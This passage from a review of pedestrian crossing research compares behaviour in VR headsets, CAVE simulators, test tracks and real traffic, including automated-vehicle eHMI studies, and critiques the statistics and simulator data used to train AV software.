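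If a statistical test finds no significant difference between crossing behavior on the test track and in a simulator, that is weak evidence that people behave the same in both, because the test can miss a real difference. To support a claim that behavior is the same, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could tolerate, and then show that the true difference is very probably smaller.

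Bhagavathula and colleagues conclude that virtual reality is suitable for evaluating pedestrian safety at vehicle speeds of up to 25 mph (40 km/h). Feldstein and Dyszak tested three speeds within this range, but their participants allowed 26 per cent less time in front of virtual cars than in front of real ones. People may well report the same intention in both settings and still time their movements differently.

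The speed result is also puzzling, because it seems to conflict with the other two experiments. If a virtual car looks faster than a real one, people should expect it sooner and be more careful, yet in those experiments they behaved as if they took too little account of the car's speed. But estimating a speed in numbers is a different task from acting on it, just as naming a distance is different from walking it.

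### Why a headset looks risky in one experiment and cautious in another

The three headset experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Cars | Response | Participants | Headset compared with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein and Dyszak | One | Step back when it is too late | Same people | Left 0.7 s less time |
| Bhagavathula and colleagues | One | Indicate intention to cross | Same people | No significant difference |
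| Schneider and colleagues | Two | Step forward to cross | Separate groups | Accepted fewer gaps and started 0.4 s later |

The number of cars cannot explain the whole pattern, because two experiments used a single car and only one of them found riskier decisions. A second car may still make hesitation matter more. Pedestrians crossing between two cars have to judge the second as the first drives past and then move at once, without the chance to watch its whole approach as they could with a single car.

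The response each experiment required is a more promising explanation for the different results. Doing nothing meant rejecting the gap in Schneider and colleagues' experiment, but continuing to accept it in Feldstein and Dyszak's. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality may be slower to make any decision, whether to accept or reject a gap. This hesitation would look like caution in the first experiment and risk-taking in the second.

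The published numbers allow a rough check of this idea. If a headset makes people hesitate for 0.45 s, about the delay that Schneider and colleagues found, participants who step back would let the car come 0.45 s closer. In Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment, the difference was 0.51 s at 30 km/h, so hesitation could explain nearly all of it. At 40 km/h, the difference was 0.93 s, and hesitation could explain only about half. A fixed delay does not grow with the car's speed, so at least part of the remaining difference probably comes from how people perceived the car.

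This calculation applies a delay from one group of people, headset and task to a different group, headset and task. A better test would have the same people step forward in some trials and step back in others, with both real and virtual cars. If hesitation is the main cause, they should look too cautious in the headset when they step forward and too bold when they step back.

The display alone is unlikely to explain this result. The experiment by Schneider and colleagues was the second of two in a German and French project summarised in *Cross-Platform Validation of Pedestrian Simulators*, a final report published by the German Research Foundation (DFG). People accepted more gaps in a headset than in a CAVE in the first experiment, but fewer in the second. The researchers used the same simulator technology both times, but in the first experiment participants walked across a two-lane road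 and the cars drove at 40 or 60 km/h. The task, the road or the speeds must therefore have helped to reverse the result.

Having to walk could make people either bolder or more careful. Someone who can speed up halfway across may accept a shorter gap, while someone who cannot see the laboratory walls may hesitate to move fast. Schneider and colleagues connected their headsets wirelessly so that users could not trip on a cable, but still suspect that uncertainty about the room made people more cautious.

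Chance differences between groups could have affected the results of Schneider and colleagues' experiment, but not those of the other two, which tested each person in both settings. In those two, however, what people learned in one setting could carry over to the other. Feldstein and Dyszak found no sign that the order of the settings mattered, although with 15 people starting in each, they could have missed a modest effect.

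Researchers can't correct a critical gap from a headset study by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Based on Schneider and colleagues' results, they would subtract about 0.6 s, but based on Feldstein and Dyszak's, they would add 0.5 to 0.9 s, depending on the car's speed.

### Comparing one simulator with another

Renting a test track and hiring drivers is expensive, so researchers more often compare two simulators. In the first experiment of the German and French project, each participant completed 36 trials in a headset and 36 in a CAVE. *Analysis of Street-Crossing Behavior* (Pala, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 30 younger and 25 older adults. Participants crossed on 58.6 per cent of trials in the headset and 42.44 per cent in the CAVE. They set off 1.78 s earlier in the headset but still had shorter safety margins.

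A car at 40 km/h travels 20 m in 1.78 s. Pala and colleagues attribute the late starts in the CAVE to the missing floor projection. This probably contributed, but it cannot be the only reason, because the CAVE in Schneider and colleagues' experiment also had no floor projection, and people who only had to step forward started at about the same time there as in the headset. The missing projection may matter more to someone who has to walk into the space where a car has just disappeared.

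A second paper, *Is the street-crossing behavior with a head-mounted display different* (Pala, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021), compares 26 twelve-year-olds with 30 young adults. Participants again crossed more often and started 1.72 s earlier in the headset, where they also had more collisions. Children took more risks than adults, particularly in the headset. The two papers do not independently confirm each other, because they come from the same project and apparently used the same young adults.

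An American CAVE with images on the floor produced a smaller difference. In *A comparison of head-mounted displays vs. large-screen displays*, Mallaro, Rahimian and colleagues had students walk across a one-lane road with continuous traffic moving at 25 mph. Sixteen students used a headset and 16 used the CAVE, which gave each eye its own image. Mallaro (2018) gives the full results in a thesis with the same title.

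| Average | CAVE | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Gap accepted | 4.63 s | 4.44 s |
| Time from first car passing to entering the cars' path | 0.97 s | 0.65 s |
| Crossing time | 2.13 s | 2.03 s |
| Time to spare | 1.54 s | 1.75 s |

People in the headset chose gaps that were 0.19 s shorter but had 0.21 s more to spare after crossing, because they entered the road 0.32 s sooner and crossed about 0.1 s faster. They therefore look riskier when judged by gap size but safer when judged by time to spare. The differences in crossing time and time to spare were not statistically significant.

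Mallaro suggests that people in the headset may have accepted shorter gaps because they could not see their own body, which a car might hit. In a later experiment by Maruhn, however, people accepted shorter gaps with an avatar than without one. Mallaro also suggests that the headset showed more pixels per degree of view, which would explain why people timed their entry better.

Newer headsets may also have reversed an earlier result. In a study by Grechkin and colleagues, which Mallaro describes, people stepping onto a moving virtual railway car timed their movements better in a CAVE than in a headset. That headset was heavier and more awkward than the one in Mallaro's experiment, and the task was boarding a train rather than crossing a road.

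### Why agreement between simulators is not enough

If two simulators give different results, such as people crossing on 58.6 and 42.44 per cent of trials, at least one result must differ from what people would do in the same real traffic. Simulators that agree may still both be wrong in the same way, because both show computer-generated cars on a display with limited resolution and neither can injure anyone.

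In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, people started crossing at about the same time in the CAVE and in the headset, but about 0.4 s later than on the test track. If the team had compared only the two simulators, they might have concluded that both measure crossing initiation time correctly.

In Pala and colleagues' experiment, faster cars led to riskier crossings in both simulators, and older adults had more collisions than younger ones in both, so it is unlikely that either effect was specific to one device. The age effect is also plausible on a real road, because older people usually walk more slowly. The speed effect is more doubtful there, since young adults in Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment ignored time to arrival only when the cars were virtual. Pala and colleagues say that both devices still need to be validated against real conditions.

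Comparing simulators is still useful for finding faults. If people start crossing much later in a CAVE without a floor display than in one with it, researchers know what to fix. But even when the two simulators give the same result, researchers have to test with a real car on a road to find out whether that result is right.

### Virtual reality at home

Maruhn tested whether people could take part in experiments at home, unsupervised, using their own phones in cardboard viewers. He compared their behaviour with results from laboratory simulators and a real setting, and concluded that the method is suitable for pedestrian studies. None of the setups he examined had absolute validity.

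Cheap viewers could broaden the narrow samples in this field by reaching many people who never visit a university laboratory. But they limit the crossing task, because participants cannot step forward or lean out to see past a parked car.

People at home rated their own behaviour as more realistic than people in the laboratory did, but such ratings are a poor substitute for comparing their behaviour with that of people on a road. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, participants in the simulators tended to say they would be more careful in real life, while those on the track thought they would take more risks. If the simulator participants were right, they accepted shorter gaps than they would in real life. But people on the track accepted more gaps than those in the simulators, so either the track made people unusually bold or the simulator participants misjudged themselves.

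### Virtual cars on a real road

In another experiment, Maruhn and his co-workers used augmented reality, which combines virtual objects with a view of the real world. Participants stood on the test track wearing a headset that showed live video of their surroundings with virtual cars added. According to DFG, the 13 participants accepted fewer gaps than people who faced real cars on the track.

This result tentatively supports the idea that headsets make people more cautious, and suggests that an unrealistic virtual street is not the reason. However, it is not fully independent of the result from Schneider and colleagues, because the researchers compared the augmented-reality participants with the same track group. If that group happened to contain unusually bold people, both headsets would appear to make people cautious. A sample of 13 people is also too small to settle the matter.

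Live video also does not give people normal eyesight. In *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026) tested 24 people with the Apple Vision Pro, Meta Quest 3 and Meta Quest Pro, and with the naked eye. Participants identified which way a letter E was facing on a phone 1 m away as the letter shrank. They also read increasingly faint letters, a test of contrast sensitivity, which is the ability to tell an object from a background of similar brightness.

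None of the three headsets gave normal visual acuity, even in a well-lit room, and acuity was worse with all three in dimmer light. Contrast sensitivity was also lower than with the naked eye. With the Quest Pro in either light and the Quest 3 in dim light, it fell to a level that counts as a visual disability. The Vision Pro did better, but only some participants reached normal contrast sensitivity with it. The dimmer light made no significant difference to naked-eye vision.

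The Quest Pro shows about 30 pixels per degree in the centre of the view and the Quest 3 shows 18, but measured acuity did not follow that order. The cameras, image processing and lenses all affect what people see, so a laboratory would do better to test its participants' eyesight through the headset than to rely on the specifications.

For a crossing study, poor contrast could matter as much as poor sharpness, because a grey car on wet asphalt at dusk is hard to see even with the naked eye. Wang and colleagues tested the cameras under indoor lighting, so their results do not show how well the cameras would work in bright daylight. In an augmented-reality experiment, the cameras affect only the real parts of the scene, such as the kerb and lane markings. The software draws the virtual car directly on the display, so the car may look sharper than the road beneath it.

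Pass-through headsets could help explain the difference between the track and the simulators. Researchers could have people judge real cars on a test track, with the naked eye in some trials and through a headset's cameras in others. The cars and the danger would be the same in both conditions. If people accepted fewer gaps or stepped back later with the headset on, the cause would have to be the headset, including its weight and limited view. If their decisions stayed the same, the simulators' virtual cars or lack of danger would become more likely explanations.

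## Comparisons with a real automated vehicle and with ordinary traffic

In most of the test-track experiments, a person drove the car and participants signalled a decision without walking across. Researchers at the University of Alcalá, near Madrid, instead had people walk across a real crosswalk in front of a self-driving car, and also across a virtual copy of the same crosswalk.

### The crosswalk in Alcalá and its virtual copy

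The comparison in *Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction in Real and Virtual Reality-Based Scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) involved 18 adults aged 24 to 62. On the street, a computer drove a converted production car, with a backup driver at the wheel for emergencies. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger field test by the same research group, with 32 people, in which the sun visor hid the backup driver.

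Participants started each trial standing with their backs to the road. When the car was about 40 m away, a researcher told them to turn around, and they took two or three steps to see past the parked vehicles. The car approached at 30 km/h and always stopped for them, braking either gently (0.9 m/s² from about 40 m away) or hard (1.8 m/s² from about 20 m).

The eHMI was a light strip on the front bumper. It was either off or lit red, and the red light turned green once the car had covered 30 per cent of its braking distance. Participants experienced all four combinations of braking and light in random order. Before that, they watched the car drive through once without stopping, so that they would not assume it would stop.

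The hard braking was still mild, at about the same rate as the gentle braking of Lau and colleagues' van. The results therefore do not show how people react to a car that brakes at the last moment.

In the virtual version, participants wore a Meta Quest 2 headset and a motion-capture suit that moved an avatar. They could walk normally in a space of 8 by 3 m.

### Why a closer car means a longer wait

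With the light off, the virtual car was closer than the real one when participants decided to cross. Letting a car come closer was a sign of taking more risk in Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment, but in Alcalá it was a sign of caution because the car was braking to let the pedestrian cross.

A car that brakes evenly from 30 km/h and stops after 40 m slows down as follows:

| Distance left before stopping | Speed | Time since braking began |
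|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 km/h | 0 s |
| 20 m | 21 km/h | 2.8 s |
| 10 m | 15 km/h | 4.8 s |
| 5 m | 11 km/h | 6.2 s |

A pedestrian who sets off when the car has 20 m left has watched it brake for 2.8 s. Waiting until it has 10 m left gives them another 2 s to watch, and by then the car has slowed to half its original speed. At a constant 30 km/h, the car would have covered those 10 m in 1.2 s, so stepping out would have been reckless.

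Time to arrival is misleading here too. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2023) published the virtual half of the work first, in *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions*. They calculated time to arrival by dividing the car's distance by its speed at the moment each participant entered its lane. The times were longest when the car braked hard with the light off, apparently because people waited until it had almost stopped. Dividing even a few metres by a speed close to zero gives a long time.

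### More caution without the light, more watching throughout

When the green light was off, people decided later and felt less safe in the headset than on the street. These differences were much smaller when the light was on. People may have been unsure what the virtual car was going to do without the light. A fixed delay caused by the headset fits the results poorly, because it would also have appeared with the light on.

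Regardless of the light, participants watched the car for longer in virtual reality in all four conditions, mainly after they had started to cross. Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest that they were more curious as well as more cautious. Half of the participants had never worn a headset before, and another third had worn one only once.

The way the team measured gaze may also have contributed. The Quest 2 has no eye tracker, so the researchers presumably inferred gaze from head direction, while on the street they had video from the car. Pedestrians on a real street can watch a car without turning fully towards it. In a headset, the narrower view means they have to turn their heads, which would make them seem to watch the car more.

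### How a virtual light can look too useful

To measure the benefit of an eHMI, researchers compare behaviour with the display on and off. If people in a headset are too cautious only when the display is off, its benefit will look too large. In an invented example, people on the street set off when the car is 15 m away with the display off and 18 m away with it on, while people in a headset set off at 10 m and 17 m. The display's measured benefit is 3 m on the street and 7 m in the headset, although the two settings differ by only 1 m when it is on.

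The Alcalá results show this pattern for hard braking. The light led people to decide earlier in virtual reality but had no significant effect on the street. Izquierdo and colleagues found the same on the street with 32 people. With the light on, participants entered the car's lane earlier only when the car braked gently, although they reported more confidence under both kinds of braking. A headset study of such a light could therefore predict a benefit that would not appear on a real road, and questionnaire answers might seem to confirm that benefit.

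The number of steps points the other way. In a window of 4 s around the decision to cross, participants took the following average numbers of strides:

| | Street, light off | Street, light on | Headset, light off | Headset, light on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 2.54 | 3.29 | 2.22 | 2.53 |
| Hard braking | 2.28 | 2.94 | 2.28 | 2.72 |

The light added about 0.7 strides on the street and 0.3 to 0.4 in the headset, so it may have quickened people's walking more on the street. Martín Serrano and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, but the differences are a reason to limit the warning about exaggerated benefits to when people decide and how safe they feel.

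Martín Serrano and colleagues think sunshine made the real light strip stand out less than the virtual one. Izquierdo and colleagues had checked that the real strip was visible in strong summer sun, but it may still have caught people's attention less easily. Researchers could test this by measuring the contrast of the real strip and dimming the virtual one to match.

The simulator's low frame rate may also have affected the results. It drew only 15 to 20 frames per second, whereas Ye and colleagues' headset can show 90. At that lower rate, a car travelling at 30 km/h moves about half a metre between frames, which could make gentle braking hard to see. A green light is easy to recognise at any frame rate, so the large effect of the light might be smaller in a simulator with a higher frame rate.

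The published descriptions also differ on when the light changed. Izquierdo and colleagues write that it turned green as the car began to brake. Martín Serrano and colleagues write that it turned green after the car had covered 30 per cent of its braking distance, which is 1.6 s later with gentle braking. If the timing differed between the street and the headset, comparing the light's effect in the two settings would be unfair.

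### What "99.9 per cent" certainty means

Martín Serrano and colleagues express the difference between the settings as a "certainty" that people were more cautious in virtual reality:

| Condition | Car closer at decision | Longer wait | Felt less safe | Braking felt harsher | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, light off | 99.8% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 99.9% |
| Hard, light off | 99.3% | 88.4% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
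| Gentle, light on | 88.0% | 67.5% | 55.6% | 58.3% | 72.5% |
| Hard, light on | 77.6% | 33.9% | 28.1% | 30.1% | 26.4% |

Each percentage is 1 minus a p-value, so the 99.8 per cent in the first row corresponds to a p-value of 0.002. If the setting made no difference, a result at least this strong in the same direction would occur in about one experiment in 500. The percentage is not the probability that people are more cautious in a headset, and it does not measure how many metres closer the car was. The team shows the distances as box plots without listing the averages.

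For the last column, the team used Fisher's method, which combines several p-values into one. For four tests, it calculates

X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄)

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom. With hard braking and the light off, the p-values are 0.007, 0.116, 0.078 and 0.121. X is 23.6, which gives a combined p-value of 0.003 and hence the 99.7 per cent in the table. Only the difference in distance reaches the usual threshold of 0.05 on its own.

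Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, but all four measures come from the same 18 people. Two of them are almost the same measure, since a car on a fixed path is always closer when someone waits longer. The method exaggerates the evidence in such cases. For example, entering one p-value of 0.05 four times gives a combined p-value of 0.002, although the three repetitions add no information.

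A cruder correction avoids this assumption by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The tests were also one-sided, so a sceptic who had not predicted the direction would double the result. With the light off, this gives 0.002 × 4 × 2 = 0.016 for gentle braking, which is still reasonable evidence of a difference, and 0.056 for hard braking, which is borderline.

The evidence that the difference disappears with the light on is even weaker. With gentle braking, people in the headset still tended to let the car come closer (p = 0.12), and 18 participants are too few to rule out a real difference. The team also tested each condition separately, but showing that the light narrows the gap between the settings requires a direct test of the change in the gap.

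### Which setting came first

The team randomised the order of the four trials but do not report balancing the order of the real and virtual settings. Their 2023 paper presents the virtual trials as a replication of the field experiments, so participants may well have encountered the real car first.

That order would probably have worked against the main finding. In Izquierdo and colleagues' field test, 24 of the 32 participants said afterwards that they felt more confident about meeting an AV as a pedestrian. People who had already seen the real car stop four times should therefore have been bolder in the headset, yet they were more cautious when the light was off. But if some participants started with the headset, practice could have made them bolder on the street and produced the same difference. A new experiment could settle this by starting half of the participants in each setting.

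### Passers-by compared with people in a headset

Few laboratories have their own automated car, but any can observe ordinary traffic. In *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool*, Angulo, Robartes and colleagues (2023) modelled a real midblock crossing (one between junctions) and compared people in the virtual copy with pedestrians on the street.

*Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool* found no statistically significant difference in accepted gap or walking speed between the street and virtual reality. The median accepted gap was 8.05 s on the street and 8.20 s in virtual reality, and average walking speeds were 1.48 and 1.57 m/s. The abstract presents this as proof that the method can replicate natural crossing behaviour.

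The critical gaps are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. In a table of earlier research, Ye and colleagues list the critical gap in this experiment as 5.12 s for 153 observed pedestrians and 7 s for 49 people in virtual reality. A car at 25 mph (40 km/h) travels 21 m in the 1.88 s between these values.

Both sets of numbers can be correct, because the median accepted gap depends on which gaps occur in the traffic. If every gap is either 4 s or 8 s long, people with a critical gap of 5.12 s and people with one of 7 s will mostly accept the 8 s gaps, so their medians will match. But if a 6 s gap occurred, the first group would mostly accept it and the second would mostly reject it.

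The way researchers generate virtual traffic can make such a match more likely. In *Rethinking infrastructure design* (2022), a related headset experiment by some of the same researchers, the team generated gaps to fit the distribution of gaps that pedestrians had accepted on the real street. A participant who took the first gap every time would reproduce the street's median accepted gap without judging the traffic. If Angulo and colleagues generated their traffic the same way, the similar medians are poor evidence that people made similar decisions.

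Angulo and colleagues also fitted logistic curves and found that the decision to cross changed at a similar rate in both settings. This rate is the steepness of the curve, and two equally steep curves can be far apart, so people may still accept different gaps in the two settings. For example, with an invented steepness of 1 per second for both curves, 71 per cent of people would accept a gap of 6 s on the street, compared with 27 per cent in virtual reality.

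The headset may not explain the difference in critical gaps, because the two groups were different people with different reasons to cross. The volunteers lost nothing by waiting, unlike a pedestrian who is late for work. Real drivers may also slow down for someone who steps out. The virtual cars in *Rethinking infrastructure design* all drove at 25 mph, and if Angulo and colleagues' cars also kept a constant speed, their participants had good reason to want a longer gap.

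To separate these explanations, researchers could recruit people who have just crossed the real street and ask them to cross the virtual one. They could also give participants a reason to hurry and let some virtual drivers slow down.

### Collecting dangerous encounters

AV software has to predict what pedestrians will do, but recordings from real streets contain few near-collisions, so some researchers want to train and test the software with data from virtual crossings. Weng, Mukoya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, examined a system at Carnegie Mellon University that records people's paths and body movements as they walk among virtual vehicles.

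Weng and colleagues began by interviewing four people who had worked with recordings of vehicles and pedestrians. One was a test engineer at a large AV company. The other three were academic researchers, one of whom worked on mobile robots, although Weng and colleagues describe all four as professionals in the AV field.

The interviewees named specific gaps in the data. One estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of the recordings they had used were uneventful. Existing datasets often reduce a person to a moving point or a box, which leaves out details such as a head turning before someone steps out. The engineer said that the company's software sometimes mistook traffic officers standing in the road for pedestrians crossing it, and that it had too few recordings of small children. The interviews are useful for identifying what is missing, but they cannot show how common these problems are across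 the industry because they covered only four people, recruited through personal contacts.

The team then had 62 people aged 18 to 37 cross a street away from a crosswalk, walk along a road beside moving vehicles and cross at a junction with stop signs. The team excluded minors and people with physical disabilities, although one reason they give for building such a system is that existing data leave out these and other groups. Some participants said they hesitated more than in real life, while others took more risks because a virtual car could not hurt them.

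### How similar is "mostly indistinguishable"?

Weng and colleagues call their virtual data "mostly indistinguishable" from real data. To test this, they flew a drone over a street near the university for an hour and recorded seven people crossing outside a crosswalk. They made short animations of these paths, along with eight from the headset and two artificial ones made of straight segments, showing the pedestrian as a red dot and the vehicles as blue rectangles. Online survey respondents saw two animations at a time and chose the one that looked more real.

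| Pair | Correct choices | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Real and virtual | 64.5% | 732 |
| Real and artificial | 89.3% | 84 |
| Virtual and artificial | 88.9% | 90 |

If people could not tell real paths from virtual ones, they would choose correctly about 50 per cent of the time. They chose correctly 64.5 per cent of the time, as would be expected if they recognised the real path in 29 per cent of the pairs and guessed in the rest. The virtual paths looked far more natural than straight segments, which are an easy standard to beat.

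The 732 comparisons are also less informative than 732 independent ones would be, because they all reuse the same 15 paths. One unusually hesitant person in the headset could have changed the result. The real street had fewer vehicles and less regular gaps than the virtual one, so people may have recognised the traffic rather than the walking.

Even a result of exactly 50 per cent would not settle the most important question, which is whether people cross in virtual reality as they do in real traffic. Someone who waits at the kerb for a gap of 7 s looks just as human as someone who accepts one of 5 s, and an observer watching a single dot cannot tell that the same person would have crossed earlier on a real street. Surveys of this kind can detect unnatural movement, but not a shift in behaviour that affects everyone.

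One respondent wrote that the fake pedestrians crossed dangerously close to vehicles and sometimes stopped in the middle of the road. Weng and colleagues reply that some real pedestrians do this, and that AVs need data about them. They are right that such data can show what a dangerous crossing looks like, but not how often people cross that way, because the team chose the traffic and told participants where to walk.

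### How errors reach simulated pedestrians

Simulated pedestrians modelled on people who are overcautious in a headset would wait where real pedestrians step out. With Angulo and colleagues' critical gap from virtual reality and the invented steepness above, 270 out of 1,000 simulated pedestrians would step out into a gap of 6 s, compared with 710 if the critical gap from the street were used. The simulation would therefore expose the driving software to this encounter less than half as often as it should.

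If a simulator distorts the effect of vehicle speed on crossing decisions, the error may lead developers in a different direction. Ye and colleagues describe a model that Tian and colleagues fitted to the decisions of 60 people in a CAVE. These people accepted shorter gaps in front of faster cars. In the model, this effect comes from how a car's image grows as it approaches. But in the research on real crossings that Ye and colleagues cite, much of it based on roadside video, pedestrians were generally less likely to accept a gap when vehicles approached faster. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because fast roads differ from slow ones in other ways. Still, simulated pedestrians based only on the CAVE data could step out in front of fast cars more readily than real people do, and a vehicle trained with them could learn to brake when nobody is about to cross.

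A model can reproduce such an error even if it never learns from human recordings. The simulated pedestrian in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* learns by trial and error. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for being hit, with smaller penalties for delay, running and near misses. It sees distances imprecisely and reacts after a short delay. Its developers checked it against ten patterns in how people cross, one of which is that people accept more gaps in front of faster cars when the time to arrival is the same. In Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment, young adults did not show this effect with real cars. If the pattern comes partly from the limits of simulators, this check counts reproducing a fault in the equipment as a success.

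Recordings of gaze and posture carry a similar risk. Martín Serrano and colleagues want to use their participants' recorded movements to generate artificial camera footage for training prediction software, but the participants watched the car for longer in the headset than on the street. Software trained on that footage might treat a long look at the car as a sign that someone is about to cross, and fail to predict that a real pedestrian will step out after a single glance.

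Developers can reduce these errors by using headset recordings for movements that roadside cameras rarely capture, such as a person turning back halfway across, and observations of real traffic for how often people accept each gap and how long they look before crossing. They would also need to set aside some of the real observations for testing, because a model built and checked with data from the same simulator can pass every test and still have that simulator's errors.

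## Walking, the visible body and the absence of real danger

Developers can learn how pedestrians move from headset recordings only if people walk normally in a headset. *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports motion-capture recordings of 179 people of various ages crossing a real road and a virtual copy of it. The crossings included normal walking, fast walking and running. There were two virtual settings, one with plenty of free floor around the participant and one with little.

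### Speed, stride and path

Speed, stride length and path differed between the real and virtual roads, but limb angles did not differ significantly. A recording of someone walking in a headset may therefore show natural arm and leg movements at the wrong pace. An animator could still use it, but a developer who needs to know how long a pedestrian will be in a lane should measure walking speed on a real road.

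In the spacious virtual setting, people walked straight for the first half of the crossing, about 2.8 m, and then began to drift. Older people and those moving faster drifted more. The narrow setting distorted movement considerably. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend a large room, a normal walking pace and a distance of about 2.8 m. They also considered comfort, since participants estimated that dizziness set in after about 17 minutes.

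Most lanes in crossing studies are wider than 2.8 m. In a 3.5 m lane, like the one Lee and colleagues used, a 1.8 m wide car in the middle leaves 85 cm on each side. A pedestrian who has walked 2.8 m from the edge of the lane is just past the car but still in the lane. The recommended 2.8 m is therefore barely enough to get past a car in one lane and far too short for two lanes.

The limit should be a fixed distance, such as 2.8 m, if people drift because small errors in each step add up. If they veer because they expect to reach the laboratory wall soon, the limit should depend on how much floor is left in front of them. Researchers could find out which explanation is correct by repeating the experiment with a wider road in a bigger room.

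Drift hardly matters for many purposes. A pedestrian who veers by 10 degrees over the last 2.8 m ends up 50 cm to one side but walks only 4 cm further. A change in speed matters more. Crossing 5.6 m takes 4.0 s at 1.4 m/s and 4.7 s at 1.2 m/s, so the slower walker loses 0.7 s of safety margin.

Baldassa, Orsini and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of an urban environment for pedestrian behavior analysis*, reached a more favourable conclusion about speed. They had 122 middle-school children stroll and cross roads in 15 virtual scenarios. The children moved faster at crossings without signals, and their speeds agreed with published figures for people on real streets. But the researchers did not compare these speeds with the same children's speeds on a real road.

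That comparison can miss a moderate error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that published average speeds range from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s. If a headset slowed children from 1.45 to 1.25 m/s, their speed would still fall within that range. Zou and colleagues' comparison with a matching real road is better suited to finding such a difference.

Some participants say they deliberately limit their movement in virtual reality. In *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Tran and Parker (2024) reviewed two of their own headset experiments, one with two lanes of traffic (32 people) and one with two pedestrians at a time (25 people). Participants walked across a 7 m street in a studio with 8 by 5 m of free floor. Six of the 32 people in the two-lane experiment said they avoided moving quickly because they were afraid of running into something in the real room.

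Four people in the same experiment felt smaller than usual, and the road seemed longer to them than it would in real life. Distance compression would make the road look shorter, so something else was probably wrong for these four. Tran and Parker suggest they should have calibrated the view to each person's height and let people practise crossing at different speeds.

### Walking, steering, stepping or pressing a button

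Walking at natural scale helps people judge distances but needs a lot of floor space. The alternatives need less, though each makes some measures meaningless.

| Way of moving | What it can still measure | What loses its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at natural scale | Decision, start, speed, turning back | Nothing, although speed and path may shift |
| Walking with doubled movement | Decision, start | Walking speed, stride length, crossing time |
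| Treadmill | Decision, rhythm of steps | Drift from a straight path, sudden stops and turns |
| Hand controller | Decision, waiting time, gaze | Walking speed, stride length, crossing time |
| Single step | Decision, start | Crossing time, hurrying, turning back halfway |
| Button | Decision | The start of walking and everything after it |

When participants use a controller, a single step or a button instead of walking across, the safety margin depends on a walking speed set by the researchers. On a 7 m road, a virtual figure moving at 1.4 m/s crosses in 5 s, while one moving at 1.0 m/s takes 7 s, so the chosen speed can determine whether the same decision to cross results in a safe crossing or a collision.

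Using a controller instead of walking is less of a problem when researchers study where people look. In the multi-lane eHMI experiment by Ye and colleagues, people aged 20 to 28 used a controller to steer a virtual figure across the road. Cars passed in both lanes at 14.4 km/h, 4 s apart, and participants waited an average of 11.5 s before crossing. The researchers counted people as misled if they looked at the cars in a lane and waited for an unusually short time before entering it, and both gaze and waiting time can be measured without anyone walking.

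The second lane is more of a problem, because a controller could make people seem better at pausing between lanes than they are. Someone steering a figure can stop it there by releasing a control, while a walker has to stop their own body with traffic on both sides. Participants in Tran and Parker's traffic experiment walked, and two of them said they had hardly considered turning back once they had started. One said afterwards that they would have stepped back if that had been an option.

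Researchers often have participants signal when they would cross, because walking in front of a real car would be too dangerous. Qi and Menozzi used virtual reality to test how signalling a decision differs from walking. In one version of their task, the 24 participants took a step forward when they would first cross and a step back at the last moment they would still cross. In the other, they walked across at the last moment. Participants let the car come closer and felt less stressed when they only had to step. The German version of the abstract gives the opposite result for stress, but this is probably a mistake, because Qi and Menozzi say the results support their hypothesis.

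Slow reactions cannot easily explain the difference, since a late reaction lets the car come closer in both versions. People may leave more time when they actually have to cross the road. The experiment may understate the effect, because the software doubled participants' movement and so made the road quicker to cross. They might have set off even earlier with natural walking.

Feldstein and Dyszak's participants stepped back when a real car on a test track was 2.8 s away, and would probably have wanted more time if they had been about to walk across. The difference between the times for real and virtual cars is easier to trust than either time alone, because participants responded by stepping back in both settings.

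Participants in Qi and Menozzi's experiment also walked without seeing their legs, which may have made them more careful. Participants in a CAVE can see their own legs. *Pedestrian Behavior in Static and Dynamic Virtual Road Crossing Experiments* (2024), from the University of Minho, compares walking with standing still in a CAVE.

### Seeing one's own body

Maruhn's participants may have accepted smaller gaps with an avatar than without one because it showed them where their feet were. In Tran and Parker's traffic experiment, which had no avatar, one participant wanted to see a body to tell where they were standing at the crosswalk. Pedestrians who are unsure of their distance to the kerb may want extra time. An avatar may also make distances look longer, as it has in some experiments. People who judge cars by distance would then accept shorter gaps, but the road would look wider too, which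 should make them more careful.

Accepting smaller gaps does not necessarily make pedestrians' behaviour in virtual reality more realistic. In Schneider and colleagues' study, people wearing a headset accepted fewer gaps than people on the test track, so bolder decisions would have brought them closer to real behaviour. Bolder decisions would have increased the error in Feldstein and Dyszak's study, where participants already let virtual cars come too close. Schneider and colleagues also gave headset users an avatar, so the lack of a visible body cannot explain their caution.

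An avatar that moves wrongly can distract participants. In Tran and Parker's two-pedestrian experiment, the system tracked the head and hands, and software estimated the positions of the elbows and legs. Twelve of the 25 participants talked about their virtual hands, and some liked being able to wave. Others found that the virtual limbs did not line up with their own. Participants rated their feeling that the virtual body was theirs at an average of 3.4 out of 5, with many answers at both ends of the scale.

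Researchers who compare two eHMIs can avoid most of these problems by giving everyone the same avatar, or none.

### Feeling present and feeling in danger

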